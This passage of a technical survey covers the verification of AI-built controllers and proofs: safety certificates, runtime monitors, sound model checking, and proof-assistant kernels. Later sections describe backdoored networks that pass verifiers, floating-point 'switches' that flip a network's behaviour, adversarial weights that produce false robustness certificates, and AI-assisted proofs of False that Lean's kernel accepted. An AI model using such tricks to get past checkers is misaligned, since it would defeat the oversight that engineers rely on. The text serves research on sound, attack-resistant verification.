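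The loop can also train a controller along with the certificate and verify the two together. Abate contrasts this with a certificate that proves only that some suitable action exists in each state, which leaves the system to work out that action while it runs. The joint proof applies only to the controller that was verified, so engineers who retrain it have to run the verifier again.

### From points to a whole region

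A computer can test the expected fall in V at any one state, but not at every state. With a Lipschitz constant, each test can also cover nearby states. This constant is a number K such that moving a distance d changes the expected fall by at most Kd. If the expected fall at a grid point is at least Kd, it can't be negative anywhere within d of that point.

Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1 and the grid divides that range into 1,000 equal intervals, with a point at the centre of each. Every state is then within 0.0005 of its nearest grid point in each variable. If K is 10, with distance measured as the largest difference in any one variable, V has to fall by at least 0.005 on average at every grid point.

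This margin rules out some valid certificates. The robot's function (2/3)^(10x) never falls on average, so no grid is fine enough to verify it. The function 0.7^(10x) falls by about 0.86% per step, and 64 grid points are enough to verify it over the first metre. But it gives a looser bound on the risk, 2.8% instead of 1.74%.

The number of variables has a larger effect on computing time. With 1,000 points per variable, a grid has a million points in two dimensions and 10¹⁸ in six. At a billion checks per second, the two-dimensional grid takes a millisecond and the six-dimensional grid takes about 32 years. Programs can use coarser grids where V falls steeply, but the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

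Other verifiers avoid a uniform grid. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of formulas, can search for a state that violates a condition. If it proves that no such state exists, the condition holds. *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) uses the flat-sided pieces into which a shallow ReLU network divides the region. Its method accepts every valid candidate Lyapunov function and no invalid ones.

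### More variables and longer requirements

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that high-dimensional verification remains difficult even with faster hardware. One test uses a ring of up to eight components, each of which affects its neighbour. With a standard linear controller, the region that the system provably never leaves covers 60.45% of the state space for two components, 4.31% for six and 0.55% for eight. Geometry explains part of this decline. The largest ball that fits in a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions but only 1.6% in eight, so a certificate with rounded boundaries misses most of a high-dimensional space even when it works well.

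Composition can help when a system has separable parts. If two robots work in different corridors and have certificates V₁ and V₂ with risks of at most β₁ and β₂, then V₁ + V₂ is a certificate for the pair with a risk of at most β₁ + β₂. A six-variable system that splits into three independent pairs of variables needs three grids of a million points instead of one grid of 10¹⁸ points. When the parts interact, as in the ring, each part's certificate must also account for the behaviour of neighbouring parts. The paper on the ring leaves a general treatment of such networks to future work.

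A certificate can also be built from the value function that many reinforcement-learning methods already train. This function estimates the total future reward from each state, usually giving later rewards less weight. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a suitable reward, subtracting the value function from a constant gives a valid certificate.

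The toy robot illustrates this for the requirement that every trip eventually ends. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step after the trip ends, and each step's reward is worth 0.9 times the one before. An ended trip is then worth 10, the corridor 8.83 and the edge 8.16. Subtracting these from 10 gives certificate values of 0, 1.17 and 1.84. The expected next value is 0.1 × 1.84 = 0.18 from the corridor and 0.8 × 1.17 = 0.94 from the edge. The certificate value therefore falls on average from both states, which proves that the trip ends with probability 1.

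The theorem covers continuous systems and all ω-regular requirements, but only if the policy meets them with probability 1, so it cannot yet certify that the probability of harm is at most 1%. It also assumes a bound on certain expected waiting times, such as the time before the robot next reaches its goal. The experiments used a 400-cell maze, where a program could calculate the value function exactly. For eight requirements, the certificates were valid exactly when the policy met the requirement. A neural value function for a continuous system would contain errors and would still need to be checked over the whole region.

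A search for a certificate can fail because none exists, even for a safe system. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, 2026), partly funded by ARIA's programme, gives the first rules under which every system that meets an ω-regular requirement with probability 1 has a certificate, provided its states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the probability is lower, certificates exist for bounds arbitrarily close to the true value. The rules for continuous states remain incomplete, and proving that a certificate exists does not help to find it.

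### Certificates written by language models

A short formula is much easier to verify than a large network, and language models can write formulas. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained transformers to write Lyapunov functions. They had no ready supply of solved problems to train on, so they started from random solutions and built problems to match. The transformers did better than algorithmic solvers and people on polynomial systems, and they found new Lyapunov functions for other systems.

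Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, use the same method for barrier certificates. They choose a random polynomial B and construct a system that always moves downhill on B, with some sideways motion added to make the paths more complex. They fine-tuned a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters on 100,000 such examples. On 1,000 new systems, it wrote a certificate that passed the check 61.0% of the time, compared with 58.7% for FOSSIL 2.0, a tool that trains neural certificates. FOSSIL did better on systems with two variables (95.2% against 81.6%) and worse on systems with five (24.3% against 50.0%).

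All 1,000 test systems came from the same generator as the training data, so each has some random polynomial that decreases as the system evolves, which may not be true of real machines. Ren and Zhao also show the model succeeding on a three-variable system from earlier literature, but a single case can't establish how well it would do on others.

General-purpose language models can find certificates without special training. In *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025), one agent looks up similar systems that the framework has already solved, and a second proposes a certificate and, where necessary, a controller. A program then tests the proposal at 5,000 points before calling an SMT solver. If the test or the solver finds a violation, the language model first adjusts the numbers in its formula and later changes the formula's structure.

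| Method | Test systems | Success at first attempt | Success with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100, with 1 to 8 variables | 41% | 90% |
| Taheri and colleagues, GPT-4o | The same 100 | 17% | 46% |
| Ren and Zhao, fine-tuned small model | 1,000 generated, with 2 to 5 variables | 61% | Not used |
| Cao and colleagues | 105, from the literature and new | 60% | 77% |

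The rates aren't directly comparable. In the first two rows, the higher figure reflects help from both solved examples and feedback. Many published test systems are also near copies of one another. When Cao and colleagues pooled BarrierBench with systems from 15 papers, only 80 of the 233 entries remained after they merged duplicates and removed redundant or unsuitable ones. BarrierBench also lets the verifier replace functions such as cosine with approximations when its solvers can't handle them.

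Cao and colleagues keep the exact conditions and send whatever the solvers can't settle to an agent that writes proofs in Lean. In the circle example, a language model wrote both W and the controller. SMT solvers proved three of the four conditions, but the fourth contained a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time. The Lean agent's first two proofs had errors. Its third proved that W rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

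The system solved 82% of the problems from the literature and 60% of the 25 that Cao and colleagues added, most of which have five or more variables. It also solved eight of the ten problems that BarrierBench's method had failed to solve.

Cao and colleagues ran five older tools on 51 of the systems, and at least one tool reported success on 19. Only 11 of these successes survived a strict recheck. Of the other eight, four relied on a small numerical tolerance allowed by the solver, and four came from a tool that checks polynomials with approximate arithmetic. Ren and Zhao's check uses a similar numerical method, so some of their 61% might not survive an exact check.

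None of these studies covers random systems, whose safety certificates need an expected value in place of a definite next step. There is little evidence yet of how well language models handle this.

A language model may fail to find a simple certificate even when one exists. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) classifies the transformer methods as local search because they don't establish that they have found the best formula. Its own method searches systematically through possible expressions, using sampled paths of the system as data.

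### Whether checking is cheaper than finding

Checking a certificate V for a finite model takes one sum per state and action, but for a continuous system it requires a proof that V does not increase on average from any state.

For polynomials with few variables, checking a certificate clearly takes less computation than finding one. One common method proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². A program that has to find both the certificate and the squares faces an NP-hard problem in which the unknowns multiply each other. Once a language model has supplied the certificate, only the squares are unknown, and standard solvers can find them quickly. On Ren and Zhao's five-variable systems, writing and checking a certificate took an average of 4 seconds, while a conventional solver took 55 seconds to find one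 and succeeded about half as often.

Formulas that include functions such as cosine are harder to check. Cao and colleagues used SMT solvers alone to recheck the 81 certificates that their full system had verified. The solvers verified all 41 certificates for polynomial systems, in under two seconds on average, but only 18 of the other 40. Raising the time limit for each condition from 30 seconds to 15 minutes increased the total only from 58 to 59. Lean, used alone, verified 34 of those 40, taking more than ten minutes each on average.

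Most of that time is spent finding a proof rather than checking it. Lean can check a complete proof without repeating the search. AI can help find both the certificate and a proof that it is valid. Good error messages make the proof much easier to find. The agent repaired 21 of 26 failed proofs when it received the type and location of each error along with relevant definitions, but just one of the same 26 when it was told only that the proof had failed.

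In high dimensions, a neural certificate is often harder to verify than to train, because training needs only samples while the verifier has to cover the whole region. It can therefore make sense to choose a certificate that is easier to verify, by training a smaller network, accepting a looser bound, or asking a language model for a formula that approximates the network.

### Certificates for a family of models

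One certificate can cover a range of probabilities, as it did for the interval on the robot's chance of slipping. Suppose the robot's chance p of moving away from the stairs is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7. The original function still works for the whole range, because the average factor, p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 3/2, is at most 1 whenever p is at least 0.6. But it gives the same 1.74% bound even when the floor is good. A function that also depends on p does better:

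```
V(x, p) = ((1 − p)/p)^(10x)
```

At one metre, this gives 1.74% for p = 0.6 and 0.021% for p = 0.7.

Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, turn this idea into a general method. A parametric MDP is an MDP whose probabilities depend on unknown numbers. The method treats each unknown as an additional state variable that never changes, so existing kinds of certificate apply to the enlarged model. It can also produce a policy as a formula in the unknowns, so engineers who later measure how slippery the floor is can insert that value to get the matching policy.

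The tool can also find which values of the unknowns are acceptable. It starts with a box that contains all possible values and tries to prove that the requirement holds throughout the box or fails throughout it. If it can prove neither, it cuts the box in half and repeats the process on each half. The boxes are smallest near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable values.

Mallik and Žikelić tested the method on three versions of a one-dimensional random walk. With the faster of two solvers, classifying 85% of the possible values took between 83 and 144 seconds. At 87.5%, one version timed out after 15 minutes. The method requires polynomial dynamics and certificates, as well as certain averages of the random disturbances, such as the mean and variance.

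The unknowns must also stay fixed during a run. Suppose the robot is a metre from the edge on a good floor and p suddenly drops from 0.7 to 0.6. V(x, p) jumps from 0.021% to 1.74%, and the original bound no longer applies. The simpler function without p gives a looser bound, but it remains valid even if p changes at every step, as long as p never drops below 0.6.

### Monitoring a certificate during operation

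The real probability may fall outside the range the engineers allowed for. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method for checking, while the system is operating, whether a certificate's expected value behaves as required. Because even a valid certificate's value often rises by chance, the monitor can't rely on a single bad step and instead collects evidence over multiple steps by betting.

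In their example, a robot approaches a target in steps of 0.01, and the certificate is its distance from the target. In the model, the robot slips backwards with probability 1/4. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on slips. If it stakes half its wealth each time, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If slips do have probability 1/4, the average factor is exactly 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. The wealth is then itself a nonnegative supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality, the result behind the safety bound β, it reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, even if the monitor runs forever.

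If the true chance of slipping is 1/2, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps. If the chance is 0.26, reaching 20 takes about 11,000 steps even with the best constant stake. So the monitor can take a long time to detect a small error, even though such an error can undermine a safety bound when repeated over many steps.

The experiments show the same pattern. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened one controller by 5%, every step violated the certificate's condition, but each version of the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, every version raised an alarm in every run. Betting according to the system's state also helps, since a certificate may fail only in some states. In a simulated building that lost 12% of its heating, a monitor that gave more weight to past observations from similar states detected the problem in all 50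 runs, after a median of 732 observations, while a monitor that weighted all past observations equally never detected it. For certificates and controllers trained as neural networks, the first kind of monitor raised alarms in 43% of the disturbed runs and the second in 11%.

The monitor doesn't need a model of the changed environment, but it must observe the system's full state at regular intervals. It also needs a limit on how far the certificate's value can drop in one interval, so that no bet can make the monitor's wealth negative. The 5% guarantee covers only false alarms. If the monitor raises no alarm, the certificate may be valid, the error may be small, or the system may not yet have visited the states where the certificate fails. An alarm can come after the harm, particularly if the first serious departure from the model is the fall itself. Giacobbe and colleagues leave the response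 to an alarm, such as overriding the controller or repairing the certificate, to future work.

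## Making the checker of probabilistic results sound

A certificate protects against errors in the program that produced it, but a faulty checker can still accept a false claim. Chatterjee and colleagues name four sources of error in verification software: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding, and faults in third-party components such as commercial solvers.

Code can have bugs even when the underlying mathematics is right. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports one in the model checker mcsta, whose code for computing expected totals, such as the average duration of a trip, fails to converge on some inputs. Users will probably notice when a program fails to converge. A wrong answer that looks reasonable is more dangerous, and an unsound algorithm can produce one even when it is implemented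 correctly.

### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration is the most widely used algorithm in probabilistic model checking. It applies the Bellman operator repeatedly, starting with a value of 0 for every state outside the target. It usually stops when two successive lists of values differ by less than a threshold.

Suppose that, from some state, a system moves to the goal with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step, moves to a dead end with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. The two exits are equally likely, so the true probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and gets 10⁻⁷ after one iteration. A program that stops when the change is below 10⁻⁶ will stop there and report 10⁻⁷. If the goal state represents a fall down the stairs, the program has reported a risk of one in ten million when the real risk is one in two.

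The rule fails because a small change from one step to the next can mean either that the value is close to the answer or that it is converging slowly. In this example, the value takes about 66 million steps to come within 10⁻⁶ of the answer. Measuring the change relative to the current value helps, but the program would still stop at 0.083. A smaller threshold would work for this model but not for one with smaller probabilities.

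Interval iteration avoids this mistake because of its second list, the one that starts from 1. For the example, the two bounds are:

| Steps | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.9999999 |
| 1 million | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 10 million | 0.432 | 0.568 |
| 70 million | 0.4999996 | 0.5000004 |

The program stops only when the gap between the bounds is small, so slow progress can't make it stop early with an imprecise answer. If a user stops it after 10 million steps, both bounds are still correct.

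The upper list can get stuck if a policy can stay somewhere forever, which is why the program first merges end components. Once it has done so, there is a limit on how long the bounds can take to meet. Let η be the smallest probability in the model, and suppose that from every state, whatever the policy does, the run has some chance of ending within I steps. Kohlen and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that after n × I steps the gap is at most

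```
(1 − η^I)^n
```

For the driving robot, η is 0.1 and I is 1, because the robot can dock directly from the corridor and fall directly from the edge. The formula guarantees a gap below one in a million after 132 steps, although the actual gap is that small after only 12 steps.

### Rounding in a safe direction

These guarantees assume exact arithmetic. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and rounds to the nearest number. Both lists for the driving robot then end at 0.0217 for the corridor and 0.217 for the edge:

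```
edge:      0.8 × 0.0217 + 0.2 = 0.21736, which rounds to 0.217
corridor:  0.1 × 0.217        = 0.0217
```

The true risk from the corridor is 1/46, or about 0.02174, so the "upper bound" of 0.0217 is false, even though the gap of zero makes the answer look exact. With safe (directed) rounding, the upper list ends at 0.0218 and the lower list at 0.0217, and the true risk lies between them.

Double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, so the rounding error is usually tiny. But it can build up over millions of steps, and even a tiny error can make the checker accept a risk that is just above the permitted limit.

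Rounding also affects the model's own probabilities. Binary floating point cannot represent 0.3 exactly, and the nearest double is slightly smaller, so a program that uses this double in an upper bound may understate the risk from the start. Kohlen and colleagues' program stores each probability as two numbers, one rounded down and one rounded up.

### A proof carried down to low-level code

Kohlen and colleagues proved interval iteration correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and extended the proof to LLVM code, a low-level language that a compiler turns into machine instructions. They first proved the algorithm correct for real numbers. They then replaced the real numbers with doubles (64-bit floating-point numbers), rounded in the safe direction, and the abstract lists with the arrays that the model checker mcsta uses. For each replacement, they proved that the results were still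 valid bounds, so they didn't have to estimate the total rounding error.

Some operations needed restrictions. For example, −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 × 1, so the program works only with numbers that are zero or positive.

The final theorem states that, for any well-formed model, the two lists the program returns enclose the true probabilities. This holds after any number of steps, so a mistake in the stopping rule could make the bounds loose but not false. The theorem does not guarantee that the lists come close together in floating-point arithmetic, although they did in every experiment.

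Verified programs are often much slower than unverified ones, and earlier verified programs for Markov decision processes used exact arithmetic. Kohlen and colleagues compared their verified program with two unverified versions in mcsta, one with ordinary rounding and one with directed rounding. On 49 benchmark instances with between one million and 100 million states, the verified program was about as fast as both and used about 20% more memory than the version with ordinary rounding.

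Their paper also shows how easily tests can miss an error. The published pseudocode for another sound variant of value iteration contains an omission that affects only 1 of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. A test on ten of these models, picked at random, would have had a 13% chance of including that one.

The proof starts from a model already in memory. Kohlen and colleagues proved that merging end components does not change the probabilities, but mcsta's code for that step is still unverified, as is the code that converts the model's probabilities to doubles. Mcsta stores each probability as a fraction of two 64-bit integers. The conversion code turns both integers into doubles and then divides twice, rounding down once and up once. But a 64-bit integer can have 19 digits, more than a double can hold, so converting it may change its value. Unless the code also controls the rounding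 in that conversion, both results could fall on the same side of the true probability.

### Verifying the algorithm, verifying a checker, or comparing tools

A verified algorithm needs no certificate, and one proof covers every result it produces. But each improvement to the algorithm needs more proof. Kohlen and colleagues acknowledge that a verified certificate checker would let developers improve the main program freely, and that the checker would probably be easier to verify.

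They also point out that the checker has to read the entire model and, for the scheme they consider, needs evidence that the end components have been merged correctly. Chatterjee and colleagues' ranks make that evidence unnecessary. Their check would also have caught the false result from value iteration. If a program submitted 10⁻⁷ as an upper bound, the checker would compute one more step, get about 2 × 10⁻⁷ and reject it.

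Nobody can prove that a language model always writes valid certificates, so the proof has to show that the checker accepts only valid ones.

The easiest approach is to run several tools and compare their answers. An annual competition for neural-network verifiers, which try to prove that a network behaves correctly on a whole range of inputs, relies largely on this. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers generally don't know the right answers beforehand, so when tools disagree about whether a property holds, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. In 2025, the organisers counted 62 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from three of the seven tools, 55 of them from one tool.

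This method cannot expose a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case from 2023, when the verifier Marabou reported success on every instance of a benchmark of image-recognition networks. No participant could refute any of these results, but they later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

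Zhou and colleagues built networks with known faults. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs while resisting standard attacks in the region around them. The 26 networks contain 206 of these hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reports an affected property as verified must be wrong. Three of the four verifiers they tested made this error: Marabou's 2023 version, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The errors occurred on fewer than half of the networks.

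The false claims by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use. It handled one kind of layer correctly only if two of the layer's settings were equal. Otherwise, it computed wrong bounds without warning. On one network, each tool had a mode in which it claimed to verify all nine properties with hidden counterexamples, so comparing the two tools' results in those modes would have shown perfect agreement. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect that its false claims come from its interaction with the commercial solver Gurobi, but they don't know the exact cause.

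The 2025 competition included 100 artificial problems with known answers for the same purpose. Such problems are useful for testing any checker, but they can't show that it has no other bugs.

### Networks that behave differently on different machines

Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that, because of rounding, broke a property on one machine but not on another. They rescored the competition, allowing an error of one in a million when they tested counterexamples. Under this rule, the number of properties proved fell for five of the seven tools, including a drop from 1,122 to 740 for the tool with the most wrong answers.

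Computers don't always add numbers in the same order, and in floating-point arithmetic the order can change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give this example in double precision:

```
2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0
2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1
```

The first sum loses the 1 because a double near 2⁵³ doesn't have enough precision to include it. Szász and colleagues used sums like these as hidden switches in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One altered network, run on a graphics processor with the software library PyTorch, identified 98.11% of digits correctly when it processed ten images at once, but only 0.11% when it processed them one by one.

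Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration detected the easiest switch, but all of them missed both a switch that depended on whether the network ran in single or double precision and the hardest switch based on the order of addition. The last result is partly theoretical, because none of the computing environments they tried triggered that switch. They conclude that a verifier has to know the deployed system's precision and, ideally, its exact order of operations.

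A checker that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates if the network it checks runs in floating point. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a formally verified program that certifies that small changes to an image cannot change a network's label for it. The program calculates in exact fractions, but its proof assumes that the network does too. On three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter in practice.

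An adversary who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a million to the value of every neuron in the last hidden layer and made the next layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost completely cancel. But single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a million plus 0.03 rounds back to a million, and subtracting the million leaves 0 instead of 0.03.

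The altered digit network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly. The program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and Murray found that at least 24 of these certificates were false. For a network that recognises small colour photographs, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued. To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding can move the network's outputs and requires a correspondingly larger safety margin. The new program rejects every certificate that the known counterexamples refute.

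Murray developed the theory, its proofs in the proof assistant Rocq, and the new program with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT. Murray also audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. The proofs cover the theory but not the program, which is written in Python.

These attacks matter for AI-built policies because the weights may come from an untrusted system. COOL-MC avoids part of the problem by running the network and recording its choices instead of reasoning about its weights. The result still applies only if the deployed network makes the same choices. If two actions have almost equal scores, the network could pick the other one on a different processor.

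### Certificates that rely on a false theorem

Even a checker with no bugs or rounding errors can accept false claims if the theorem behind its certificates is wrong. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) contains such a theorem. The theorem uses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. It states that the system stays safe forever with probability 1 if the controller keeps the expected rate of change of h at or above −h at every moment.

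Without randomness, the idea is sound because h may shrink as the system approaches the boundary, but it shrinks ever more slowly and never becomes negative. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows that the idea can fail when there is noise. Its counterexample is a particle that moves at random along a line, with no tendency to go left or right. The safe region is x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is 0, which is never below −x in the safe region, so the condition holds. But a particle that starts at 0 is as likely to be on the unsafe side as on the safe side at any later time. Even a particle that starts far inside the safe region will eventually leave it with probability 1.

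The error is in the proof's use of induction. The proof divides time into periods when h is above a chosen level and periods when it is below, and handles them one after another. This covers all of time only if the periods eventually extend to infinity. When the random particle reaches the level, it crosses it infinitely often in an instant, so all the remaining periods fall within that instant and the proof does not cover any later time. A proof assistant would have required a proof that the periods cover all of time.

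So and colleagues list five later papers that used the guarantee. They also give a corrected condition. If the noise doesn't fade near the boundary, the controller must push the system away with a force that grows without limit, and fast enough, as the boundary gets closer, which real motors can't do. The supermartingale certificates described earlier are unaffected because they guarantee only that the probability of harm is at most β.

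Theorems about certificates can also fail by requiring functions that cannot exist. Braun and Kellett showed this in *Comment on "Stabilization with guaranteed safety using Control Lyapunov–Barrier Function"* for two of the main results of a 2016 method, which steers a system to a resting point while avoiding a bounded set of unsafe states. The published examples therefore did not meet the method's assumptions, and a checker that tested every assumption correctly would have rejected all of those examples.

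### Unverified parts around a verified checker

Even if the checker and its theorem are correct, other software still has to pass the right model to the checker and run its code correctly.

| Part | How a false bound could get through | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | It confuses the numbers of two states, so the label "fallen" marks the dock | Test queries with known answers |
| Model construction | It drops a transition that leads to harm and rescales the others | A second, independently written program that builds the same model |
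| Export | It writes six decimal places, so a probability of 10⁻⁷ becomes 0 | Exact fractions in the file |
| Compiler | It reorders additions or ignores the rounding direction | A verified compiler, or settings that forbid such changes |
| Hardware | It rounds incorrectly or corrupts a number in memory | A second run on a different kind of processor |

The export error is especially hard to notice in the value-iteration example. The probability of staying put, 0.9999998, rounds to 1 and the other two round to 0, so the three probabilities still add up to 1. The checker would then accept a risk of zero, which is correct for the exported model, even though the state's real risk is 50%.

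Kohlen and colleagues are replacing mcsta's parts one at a time with verified versions. Researchers had already verified two of its graph algorithms, including one that finds end components. Users keep a complete model checker in the meantime, but its guarantees depend on the unverified parts being correct.

### A checklist for judging a checker

An engineer deciding whether to rely on a checker can ask:

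1. What exactly does the proof cover: a formula on paper, an algorithm on real numbers, or the code that runs?
2. Has a proof assistant checked the theorem that turns a valid certificate into a safety claim? If not, has anyone tried the theorem on simple systems with known answers, such as a particle that moves at random?
3. Does the checker test all the theorem's assumptions, including the ranks needed for lower bounds?
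4. Does it use exact fractions or directed rounding, and does this include the step that reads the probabilities?
5. Would its bounds still be true if it stopped at the wrong time?
6. Does it reject false certificates? For the driving robot, it should reject an upper bound of 0.0217 on the risk of falling. It should also reject a list that gives every state a docking probability of 1.
7. When it meets an input it doesn't support, or a number too large to store, does it refuse to certify the result?
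8. Which libraries does it share with the program that produced the certificate?
9. If a neural network chooses the actions, does the deployed network use the same precision and order of operations as the one that was checked?
10. Which programs handle the model between the original file and the checker, and who has tested them?

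## Using proof assistants to check proofs written by AI

While a certificate checker handles only one kind of claim, such as an upper bound on the probability of reaching certain states, a proof assistant can check any claim that can be stated in its logic, given a complete proof. People used to write these proofs by hand with the help of search programs, but language models now write many of them.

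### How the kernel stays small

In Lean, the line for the edge of the staircase in the delivery robot's certificate looks like this:

```
example : (8/10 : ℚ) * (22/1000) + 2/10 ≤ 22/100 := by norm_num
```

The symbol ℚ makes Lean calculate with exact fractions, and `norm_num` is a tactic, a program that searches for a proof. To prove the inequality, the tactic has to produce a proof term, which spells out the argument in Lean's core language, and the kernel checks that term step by step. If a bug made the tactic "prove" the same line with 21/100 on the right, the term would contain an invalid step and the kernel would reject it. Bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten soundness, as Lean's reference manual points out. The same holds when a language model writes the proof, because that proof also has to end in a term that the kernel accepts.

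In Isabelle and a smaller system, HOL Light, a theorem is a protected value that only a few trusted functions can create, and every tactic has to call those functions. The university lecture notes *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describe this design. Lean and Rocq instead produce a proof term, which a different program can recheck later. Neither design guarantees soundness, since the trusted functions or the kernel may contain an error.

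If an error lets a proof assistant's kernel accept both a statement P and its negation, the kernel can be used to prove any statement Q, such as "the robot never falls". "P or Q" follows from P, and Q then follows from "P or Q" and the negation of P. A fault in an obscure feature can therefore support a false theorem about something unrelated.

A faulty certificate checker can also accept a false bound, but its input is little more than a list of numbers. Lean's kernel has to handle recursive functions and data types that users define, which gives a hostile author many more ways to exploit a bug.

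### Safety arguments that need a general proof

A proof assistant would be a clumsy way to check the robot's certificate, and even clumsier for a certificate with a million states. Checking these certificates takes only simple arithmetic, which Chatterjee and colleagues' verified checker does quickly.

Other parts of a safety argument have no fixed form. Chatterjee and colleagues used Isabelle to prove the theorem that turns a valid certificate into a bound. Cao and colleagues used Lean when a certificate's conditions contained a cosine that their solvers couldn't handle. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, by the verification company Runtime Verification, describes translating parts of Linux into Lean because some properties depend on the values in the program, such as whether an attempt to take a lock succeeded. AI systems write the proofs where they can. The company says that nothing AI-generated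 needs to be trusted, because Lean's kernel checks every proof.

A proof assistant can also join separate results. If one theorem bounds the risk of a policy and another shows that the robot's code implements that policy, Lean can combine them into a theorem that bounds the risk of running the code. Trust in the whole argument then depends on Lean's kernel, which checks the proof.

### Proofs of False in 2026

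In March 2026, the researcher Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, to search for proofs of False. The search produced seven in Rocq and some in the independent checkers for Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel.

In July, Patrick Hulin found the first of that summer's faults in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. According to Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026), an attacker could exploit the fault only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had more direct ways to get an invalid proof accepted.

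The next fault, which was more serious, came to light after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel written in the programming language Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour, as Lean's creator recounts (de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

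The two kernels had accepted the proof because of unrelated faults. Lean's kernel lacked a check that nanoda performed, and the week-old copy of nanoda lacked a different one. Nanoda's fault had already been reported, and a current copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report.

Some users suggested restricting the Lean features that let people reach the kernel directly. De Moura calls this misguided, since an attacker can bypass the rest of Lean anyway, so the kernel has to reject bad input on its own.

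Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more faults, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity. Lean's notes on version 4.33.0 (2026) list three more soundness faults found through this work, and a possible fourth. Selsam later reported three more ways to prove False, found with OpenAI's internal models. Lean's patch release of 21 August (2026) fixed them, and the full release of 14 September, Lean 4.34.0 (2026), included the same fixes.

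| Release with the fix | Soundness faults | Found by | What still rejected the false proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 1 | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | A check in a separate process |
| 28 July | 1 | Kumar, with AI assistance | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 10 August | 3 | Selsam, with OpenAI's cybersecurity AI | Nanoda for all three; a separate process for two |
| 21 August | 3 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda for two; probably another kernel, lean4lean, for the third |

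That makes eight faults in a month, although one was in Lean's memory management and another in its module system. The March search, which found nothing, was therefore weak evidence that the official kernel was sound. All eight required deliberately constructed input, so they are very unlikely to have affected theorems that people proved in good faith.

People have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, as its co-creator Lawrence Paulson acknowledges in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the fake disproof.

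### Checking an exported proof

Lean's guide to validating proofs advises users to treat AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious unless somebody has reviewed them. A Lean file is also a program. It can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, and it can redefine Lean's own notation. A tool named comparator keeps this code away from the final check:

1. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file.
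2. Comparator processes the AI's files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the finished proof to a data file that contains no code to run.
4. Outside the sandbox, one or more kernels check the exported proof. Comparator also confirms that the statement matches the trusted one and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

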